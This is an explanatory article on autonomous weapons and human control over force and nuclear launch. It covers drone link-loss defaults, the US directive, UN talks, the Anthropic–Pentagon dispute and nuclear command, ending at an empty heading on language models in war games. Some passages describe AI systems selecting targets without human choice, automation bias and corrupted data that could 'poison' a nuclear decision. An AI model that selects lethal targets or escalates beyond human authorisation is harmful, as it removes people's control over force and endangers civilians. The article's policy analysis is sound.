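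The other response is guidance that needs no link. The operator selects a target on the video, and software on the drone recognises it and steers the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. These are wartime estimates, not from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller improvement would explain why armies want the technology.

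Ukraine's security service described a similar fallback after its attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. It said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads detonated automatically at their targets. These were parked bombers that people had chosen well in advance.

That same month, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it doesn't establish how often or how well the drone does this. If it is right, the V2U could attack a truck that no person had selected, whereas a drone that flies itself the last 500 metres to a truck its operator selected is carrying out a human decision about that truck.

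### Continue, return or self-destruct?

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when its communication link fails. A warehouse robot that stops when it loses contact is usually safe, but if weapons did the same, an enemy could stop attacks by jamming the link.

Continuing an attack after losing the link makes the most sense if a person has just chosen the target. A drone flying at 25 metres per second that loses its link 500 metres from the target will arrive in 20 seconds, and the scene probably won't change much. From 10 kilometres away, it needs 400 seconds. In that time, a lorry at 50 km/h can drive more than 5 kilometres, and a bus may have parked in its place. Designers can limit this risk by letting the weapon continue only for a set time and only towards the object the operator selected.

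Returning preserves the weapon and gives the operator another chance. It suits large drones that can land. A small munition may not have enough battery to fly back, and soldiers may not want a live warhead coming towards them with no working link. The weapon also has to find its way back, which is difficult if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation too.

Self-destruction keeps the weapon from later hitting the wrong target or falling into enemy hands. But falling fragments can hurt people below, so it is a poor default over a town or one's own troops. It also lets an enemy destroy an expensive weapon just by jamming it.

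A sensible design might combine these defaults, so that a weapon that loses its link continues if it is in the last few seconds of an approved attack, returns if it has not yet begun one, and destroys itself over open ground if it can't get back. This would be harder to test than a single default, and a commander would need to know which action applied at each stage. Nobody could abort after the link was lost, and whoever orders the launch accepts that limitation.

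### What the US directive requires

The best-known national rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the rules don't require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the quoted phrase from the 2012 edition without clearing up its ambiguity.

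The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time frame and an area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must terminate the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. If its communications are also jammed, it can't get that input, so it must terminate the attack. A weapon that loses its link but can still finish within those limits may continue.

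Operators must have a display they can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The military services must certify that they have trained the operators. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, also require an ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The principles don't specify whether a person or the machine should do this, or how fast.

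How these rules apply depends on who selects the target. In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. A drone that homes in on the tank its operator marked would be semi-autonomous, while one that attacks any tank of that model would be autonomous, even with a supervisor who can override it.

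Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from this approval supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select materiel and not people as targets. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx presumably qualify in that role. The exemption makes sense given how little time operators have to respond, but it covers the kind of system that shot down the Tornado. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing, training and deactivation.

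The first edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly barred unmanned semi-autonomous weapons that lost communications from selecting targets an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 edition omits this rule and has no equally plain replacement. The practical effect may be small, because a weapon with a mode for selecting its own targets counts as autonomous and would normally need the senior review.

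The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists an enacted requirement to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about which weapons go through the review, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict it is.

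### Has the directive changed in 2026?

President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and requires annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The department does not appear to have published a new edition by late October, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its rules.

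US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new edition would keep autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

The Pentagon already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report by Bloomberg News. A chapter on the future describes an expected shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements can both be true, since the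 chapter is about the future and the official was describing current practice.

Such a shift would make monitoring more important. Before the department fields a weapon that needs senior review, the 2023 directive requires monitoring that can detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use. In October, the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey measured them against a 2021 memo on responsible AI rather than the directive. The office that helps teach those guidelines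 was allowed to hire ten people but had three in February.

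## Should a human approve every use of force?

Warships and air-defence batteries already have modes in which no one approves each shot. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the law should allow this, and for which targets. Nearly all say that people should stay in control of force, but they have at least three different rules in mind.

### Three rules for one weapon

Suppose an army has a drone that can recognise tanks and dive into them.

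If a person must approve each attack, someone has to look at every tank a drone finds and order the strike. In 2013, the advocacy group Article 36 demanded something close to this when it called for control "over individual attacks".

A looser rule would have people set limits in advance and keep the power to intervene. The commander might let the drone choose and attack tanks, but nothing else, in one valley for 20 minutes, and call it off if a refugee convoy appears. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* covers UN talks in 2023 in which experts discussed such limits on target types, duration and area. Maat for Peace, an Egyptian campaign group, asked for similar limits in September 2026, along with the ability to disable a weapon immediately.

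The third possibility is to add nothing to the existing law of war. The commander could then send the drone across a whole province for two days if its attacks could be expected to be lawful. The law might well forbid such a mission because of the likely harm to civilians, but not because nobody approved the strikes.

The distinction between approval and limits is not sharp, because one "attack" can include many strikes. A commander who approves an attack on a particular company of tanks may have approved ten strikes in a single decision.

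Even Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning against autonomous weapons, does not ask for a person to approve every use of force. According to A News, a Turkish broadcaster, it wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

### Judgements the law requires

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) list three arguments against letting machines select and attack targets on their own: the weapons couldn't comply with the law of war, nobody would be accountable for their attacks, and they would violate human dignity.

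The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. They must also take feasible precautions, and they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

A tank can be identified by its appearance, but a person's legal status can depend on what they are doing. A soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is protected, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection for as long as they take part. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violating that law (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*,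 2026).

Proportionality is even harder to automate. Destroying a fuel lorry parked beside a clinic might be lawful if an enemy advance depends on that fuel, and unlawful an hour later if the advance has been called off, even though the lorry looks the same on the drone's camera.

But the drone does not have to make this judgement if the commander can make it before launch. In open sea with no civilian ships within 50 kilometres, there is little to weigh. The ICRC accepts a version of this reasoning for objects. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, and not objects that are military only because of their current use. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. A weapon launched while the bus was a lawful target could hit it after it had stopped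 being one.

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that human control may become unnecessary for complying with that law, or even detrimental to it. This could be right if machines become better than people at telling who is a lawful target. Showing that they have would take good evidence from realistic conditions, and armies publish very little of it. For now, the legal argument for human approval seems strong for weapons aimed at people and much weaker for ones that can only hit missiles or tanks.

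### Somebody to answer for a killing

A court can try a soldier who deliberately shoots a prisoner, but if an autonomous weapon kills one, there may be nobody to convict, because war crimes generally require some kind of guilty mind. The programmer may have written the code years earlier with no such intention, and the commander may not have foreseen the mistake. SIPRI (2020), a Stockholm peace research institute, describes a related worry that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between the human decision to use force and its consequences.

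Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN expert talks, said in March 2026 that some states want new rules to close this supposed gap (ThePrint). States that see no gap can point out that the law already binds states and individuals, and that launching a weapon without understanding it is itself a human decision. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) suggests modelling human control on the responsibility of commanders, who are liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. This doctrine doesn't transfer neatly to weapons, because it requires a subordinate to commit a crime, and a machine can't.

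Human approval does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for a death. The captain of the USS Vincennes personally approved the attack on an Iranian airliner, and the US Navy punished nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Still, investigators could ask the captain what he had believed and why. If software had made the decision, they would have had to examine the software to work out why the ship fired.

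### Dignity and mercy

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in November 2026 that allowing fully autonomous weapons to kill would mean "crossing a moral red line", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The thought is that a decision to kill should at least be made by someone who can grasp what killing a person means, whereas a machine only matches sensor readings to a target profile. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, likewise presents human control as a way to protect the dignity of human life.

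Being killed by a machine may be no less dignified than other ways of being killed in war. Artillery crews kill people they never see, and a soldier who shoots someone out of hatred does not show them respect. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, those it spares would presumably rather live than die by a more dignified procedure.

The argument is more convincing when it is about mercy. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once aimed at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't shoot, because he could no longer see the man as an enemy. Shooting would have been lawful, so a machine that followed the law perfectly would have fired. Nobody knows how often soldiers show this kind of restraint, and it has to be weighed against the killings that only people commit. The argument also applies only to weapons that target people, since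 shooting down a cruise missile doesn't violate anyone's dignity.

### Wars that start too fast

Suppose two hostile countries have automatic defences along their border, and one system mistakes a flock of birds for a drone attack and fires into the other country. The other system detects the fire and shoots back at the launchers. Both systems may have worked as intended, and the exchange could be well under way before either government knows about it. Knight Capital's staff were too slow to halt their own trading program, and in a border clash the two sides would also have to trust each other enough to stop at the same time.

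There is little direct evidence because no such war has happened. The speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran for a 2020 report. A single game can show how this might happen but not how likely it is.

Machines can also make a crisis easier to calm. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The drone had no crew to avenge, which is a reason to use weapons without people on board but not to let weapons choose their own targets. A sensible limit would be to let automatic systems shoot down what is coming at them but require a person to order any strike on the other side's territory.

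### Speed, jamming and the cost of asking

The most practical objection to requiring human approval is that a person often can't give it in time, as when a fast missile is heading for a ship, or can't give it at all because the enemy has jammed the radio link. A strict approval rule would then mean losing the ship or abandoning the attack.

This rules out requiring human approval for every use of force, but people can still set limits in advance. A ship's crew can decide beforehand when the automatic mode may fire and at what, and a jammed drone can finish an attack on a target its operator has already chosen. Under such limits, a jammed drone whose operator hadn't chosen a target would have to abort. In Ukraine, where jamming is common, this would waste many drones, and soldiers might be killed by targets the drones could have hit.

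### Human error and anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. He argues that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers in some situations. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It doesn't panic or want revenge, and it isn't prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

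Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's medical service. About one in ten soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half thought civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were roughly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians.

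These figures make it hard to defend an idealised view of human judgement. But they don't show that robots do better, and Arkin himself has supported a moratorium on the weapons until they can. Soldiers also sometimes refuse unlawful orders, whereas robots would carry them out.

Autonomous weapons may also make mistakes in a different pattern from soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot at a family's car at one checkpoint, but if a software update makes a weapon mistake a certain model of car for a military vehicle, every copy will make the same mistake until somebody notices, much as a single fault stopped a hundred robotaxis in Wuhan. A lower average error rate could therefore come with a higher risk of a massacre. This is a reason to limit how many attacks such weapons can make before a person checks the results, even if they are more accurate than soldiers.

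An army could also benefit from software's lack of fear or anger without letting it start attacks. The software could veto attacks that people order, for instance when it detects children near the target.

### What if the enemy doesn't follow the rule?

If seconds matter, a country that requires human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Both sides might prefer that neither had fully autonomous weapons, yet build them because neither can be sure the other won't. Singapore made a similar point about treaties at a UN meeting in September 2026, saying that a binding agreement would hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and use these weapons stayed out of it.

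A requirement for human approval would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting.

However, armies already accept limits that an enemy may ignore, such as the ban on killing prisoners. Some limits also require them to give up little. In 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, in a protocol that major military powers later joined. Autonomous weapons are more useful than blinding lasers, so a complete ban would be much harder to get. A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people would still allow missile defence and most anti-tank weapons, and it would weaken an army less than giving up all autonomy.

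### Is the existing law enough?

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons whether or not states write a new treaty, and an indiscriminate attack is unlawful no matter who or what selected the target. On this view, the amount of human control matters only if it affects whether an attack is lawful.

This is logically coherent, but the law mostly describes results and leaves each state to work out what a weapon needs to achieve them. States review their own new weapons, usually in secret. One state might accept a weapon that searches for vehicles for two days, while another might allow only 20 minutes. Austria told the September meeting that it wants legal clarity because a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. States have also agreed on separate protocols for mines and incendiary weapons, even though the existing rules already applied to them.

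Taken together, the arguments don't support a rule that a person must approve every use of force. Such a rule would forbid a ship to defend itself against the fastest missiles, and an officer who approves whatever the screen shows would satisfy it. The arguments for limits on target, area and duration are much stronger. Requiring individual approval makes most sense when the target is a person, because nearly every argument for human control is strongest in that case and speed is usually less of an obstacle.

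### What the UN experts agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group of governments spent 30 days of meetings writing "elements" of a possible agreement. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

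The elements include the group's first agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Before the group adopted the September version, In den Bosch explained that it covers systems based on what they can do, not what their designers built them for, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Under this reading, telling a weapon to look for tanks isn't enough to exclude it, but it is excluded if people pick out a particular formation of tanks themselves. This is close to the distinction in the Pentagon's directive.

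On his reading, a system with an automatic mode would apparently count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew approved every shot. But the description only defines which weapons the rules cover and doesn't forbid any of them.

In March 2026, ThePrint quoted a draft that called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". By September, delegates were instead referring to "control and human judgment", which is necessary under the elements to uphold the law that applies in armed conflict. People therefore need enough control to obey the law, but the elements don't explicitly require them to approve each attack. Italy said that people could exercise the control directly or indirectly. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the wording creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

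Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The text no longer refers to ethics, to design and development, or to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that people authorise any material change to a weapon's mission and targets. Without that requirement, a weapon could in principle adjust by itself the limits a commander had set, though the general rule about control might still forbid this.

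### Why states disagree

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records governments explaining their positions at a preparatory meeting a week after the experts finished.

The United States called the agreement on control and human judgment a critical advance. It wanted several more years of work on how existing law applies and on when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also proposed that states voluntarily share their practices. It has long preferred the word "judgment" to "control". Miller cites a 2019 speech in Geneva by Karl Chang, an American official, who doubted that anyone could determine how much human control the law requires.

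Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans on autonomous weapons. It thinks existing law fully applies to them and that they could reduce the harm war does. It also called human control important for obeying the law, but said each state should decide what form that control takes, which makes it hard to say what would count as a violation.

Israel gave fewer reasons. It called the CCW the most appropriate forum and stressed that the experts' report did not settle the legal nature of any agreement.

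Brazil wanted negotiations on a binding protocol and said that just continuing to talk was unacceptable. It complained that the final text had weakened the prohibitions and left out the existing ban on weapons whose effects can't be anticipated or limited. Austria insisted that people must always stay in control. It objected that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and said another round of discussion wouldn't resolve the remaining disputes.

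The ICRC also wanted a binding protocol that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and ones that target people. It supports the second ban partly because such weapons could spread beyond the battlefield. Police forces might start using them, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary, and armed groups or criminals might get hold of them. The ICRC welcomed the statement that accountability can't be transferred to a machine, but called the lack of specific guidance on how to keep control "a missed opportunity".

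### The vote and the November conference

In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement reported by A News. A year earlier, the General Assembly had only asked the CCW's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Its resolutions don't bind states, so a government can vote for one without promising to accept a treaty.

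Other counts are lower because they measure something narrower. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that wanted the CCW to start negotiating. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55 percent of its members, which would have been enough to start negotiations under majority voting.

The CCW's review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The United States instead proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to write, according to NPR, as relayed by IBTimes UK. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand.

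The talks ended on 21 November with a new mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately.

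Accounts differ on which states opposed binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, puts most of the blame on Russia and says diplomats thought the Americans had sought a compromise. It also lists France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law, while NPR counted both among the states calling for a timetable to negotiate one. France had said in September that it could accept negotiations but was ready to compromise on the mandate, which may explain some of the confusion.

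If the CCW fails again in 2028, supporters could negotiate a treaty outside it. That is how states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States or Russia. Such a treaty could go further than anything the CCW is likely to produce, but it wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While diplomats argued about a treaty, the American company Anthropic tried to limit military use of its AI by contract. It had an agreement with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, and the department demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions.

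Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, but that today's AI models weren't reliable enough to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He also said that the department had turned down an offer to work together on making them more reliable. His objection is much narrower than that of campaigners who oppose machines that kill on principle.

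The department replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a company deciding what the military could do. Officials argued that law and policy already set the limits, and that commanders shouldn't have to worry about a supplier's terms during an operation. According to The Washington Post, an official asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude against an incoming nuclear missile, and the two sides disagreed about his answer. The official said Amodei told them to call the company. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to allow missile defence.

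Both sides had a point. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But suppliers routinely say what their products can't safely do, and a jet engine maker would not be expected to certify an engine for conditions in which it might fail. If the department didn't want such weapons, the exception would have limited it little at the time, though it might have limited it more later, since the department was about to revise its rules.

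On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the military to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department. Its published wording bars using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because that limit depends on department policy, relaxing the policy would also relax the limit.

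Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the president's order and one version of the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. The department had also issued a designation under a second law, which Anthropic had to challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, that court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, weighing a financial loss to one company against judges interfering with how the military obtains AI during a conflict. Neither court had to decide whether a person should approve an attack, and their interim rulings left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts but able to work with other agencies.

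## Is the decision to use nuclear weapons reserved to humans, and why?

Governments mostly agree that a person must make the decision to use a nuclear weapon. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have said so publicly, but no treaty requires it. Governments have not agreed on whether a person must approve a drone strike.

The case for reserving the decision to humans is stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other weapon. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and no long-range nuclear missile is known to accept an abort command in flight. The objection that humans decide too slowly is also weaker than it is for a warship under missile attack, which may sink if its crew waits. A country with nuclear submarines hidden at sea can wait for an attack to be confirmed and still retaliate.

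### From sensor to launch

In the United States, satellites usually give the first warning of a missile attack by detecting the heat of rocket engines. Radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. Officers compare the satellite and radar data to judge whether the attack is real, and senior commanders brief the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch.

| Link | What happens | Can a machine do it without taking the decision? |
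|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars detect missiles | Yes, machines already do |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Partly, but its conclusion may settle the matter |
| Decision | The president orders a launch or declines | No |
| Transmission | The military sends a coded order to the crews | Yes, if it can only pass on a genuine order |
| Launch | Crews check the code and fire | Yes, but nobody is left to question a strange order |

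Coded locks on many American weapons help enforce the rule in hardware, because nobody can arm these weapons without the code. It is much harder to ensure that automation used before the decision leaves the president a real choice.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If assessment and briefing take ten minutes, and sending the order and launching take another ten, the president has ten minutes to decide. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in 15 minutes, which on these assumptions leaves no time to decide. The deadline only applies if the president wants to launch before the first explosions, for fear of losing US land-based missiles.

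### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad.

Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. He thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket engines.

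Petrov's job was to assess warnings. He had no authority to launch weapons, and the leadership would still have had to decide whether to do so. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the satellite alarm alone would have led to a launch. Petrov's report was still important, even if he did not single-handedly prevent a nuclear war, because it kept a false warning from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to consider it.

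The case shows that a person can use knowledge that nobody has put into the machine, such as how a sensible enemy would attack, but it doesn't show that people do this reliably. Petrov later said that he had been only about half sure, and an officer guessing at random would have been right half of the time. He also thought that colleagues with a purely military training might have passed the alarm on. If officers recognise 90 percent of false alarms, they have only about a 35 percent chance of recognising ten in a row.

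People have also caused false alarms. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live computers of the North American air-defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. In 2018, an employee in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to correct it.

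Petrov's reasoning would not have helped in 1979, because the screens showed the kind of large attack he would have believed. Officers resolved that alarm by checking directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. An independent source of information is therefore probably a better safeguard than one person's good sense.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985 so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The system is often called "Dead Hand", and many descriptions make it sound fully automatic. The best accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who worked on it, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

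In that account, the high command first had to switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors then looked for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether it could still communicate with the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that flew over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

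On this evidence, Perimeter automated the transmission of the order and part of the assessment, but left the last step to people. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a version without the officers and that the leadership rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Outsiders don't know whether the officers still have the same role, or what they would have done if every instrument had indicated that Moscow was destroyed.

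### Would an automatic response deter better?

If retaliation is automatic, an enemy can't hope to prevent it by destroying a country's leaders before they can order it. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that faster missiles were leaving American presidents too little time, and that the United States needed an automated system of its own. Yarynich made a subtler argument for Perimeter, that a leader who receives a doubtful warning can switch the system on and wait, because retaliation will follow if the attack turns out to be real.

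But a system can only deter an enemy who knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. A state can also get Yarynich's benefit without automation. Each new British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander has to establish that this has happened before opening the letter, and has weeks rather than minutes to do it.

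A fully automatic system would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose the chance of a deliberate attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and automatic retaliation would halve it. The system would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If an accidental war would be as bad as a deliberate one, the system would have to start fewer than one every 2,000 years on average to do more good than harm. Its operators would need about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch to be 95 percent confident of this from experience alone. They could test the parts separately, but not the whole system in a real nuclear attack. The American warning system had two serious false alarms within seven months, the one in November 1979 and another in June 1980, when a computer chip failed.

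### What governments have promised

The main commitments differ in how much of the chain they cover.

| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political statement |
| United States and China, 16 November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
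| US defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | The "positive human actions" that carry out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a statute, with no penalty |
| UN resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole | Not binding |

The US-China statement is the narrowest, since it would allow a machine to produce the warning, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person then decided. The 2022 statement is wider because it also covers "informing" the decision, which a warning does. Under the American statute, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine, but the statute does not limit the use of AI to advise the president beforehand.

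The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human "control and oversight" of nuclear systems that use AI until all nuclear weapons are gone. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine votes against included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

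Three of those governments, the United States, Britain and France, had promised something very similar in 2022. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that they objected because the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems. Russia said it was premature for the General Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves. It does not appear to have made a public promise of its own. China abstained for reasons similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons. Pakistan, which also abstained, thought the text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how states run their systems.

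India also abstained, but told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Mexico is leading an initiative to keep AI from deciding whether to use any weapon of mass destruction, as its foreign minister explained in La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026).

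A binding rule still seems far off. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). In December, the 75 parties to the separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for human control over them, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting (WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*). Even if all nine agreed to such a rule, it would be at least as hard to verify as one for drones.

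### Deciding or confirming?

A president who has ten minutes, one assessment and a recommended response may do little more than confirm the machine's conclusion. This would still satisfy the US-China statement. Automation bias makes such deference more likely, and RSIS adds that a model's recommendation can seem more objective than a human one. Warning systems like these have also produced very few real alerts and have never detected a nuclear attack, so engineers have little data to train or test a model. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports experts' concern that false or corrupted data could "poison" the decision.

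AI could also weaken the checks that worked in 1979. Suppose satellites and radars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a false attack on a given day. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. But if one AI program interprets the data from both, a single mistake can produce two matching warnings, and officers would wrongly believe that each confirmed the other.

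A human really makes the decision only if the people assessing a warning have independent information, which the Patriot crews also needed, and the leader can decline to launch without losing the means to retaliate. A policy of never launching on a warning alone would help more than a better display, because it would give the leader hours instead of minutes to decide. Critics of this policy answer that the country might lose its land-based missiles while it waited. That is a real military disadvantage, though a smaller one for a country with submarines at sea.

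### Language models in nuclear war games

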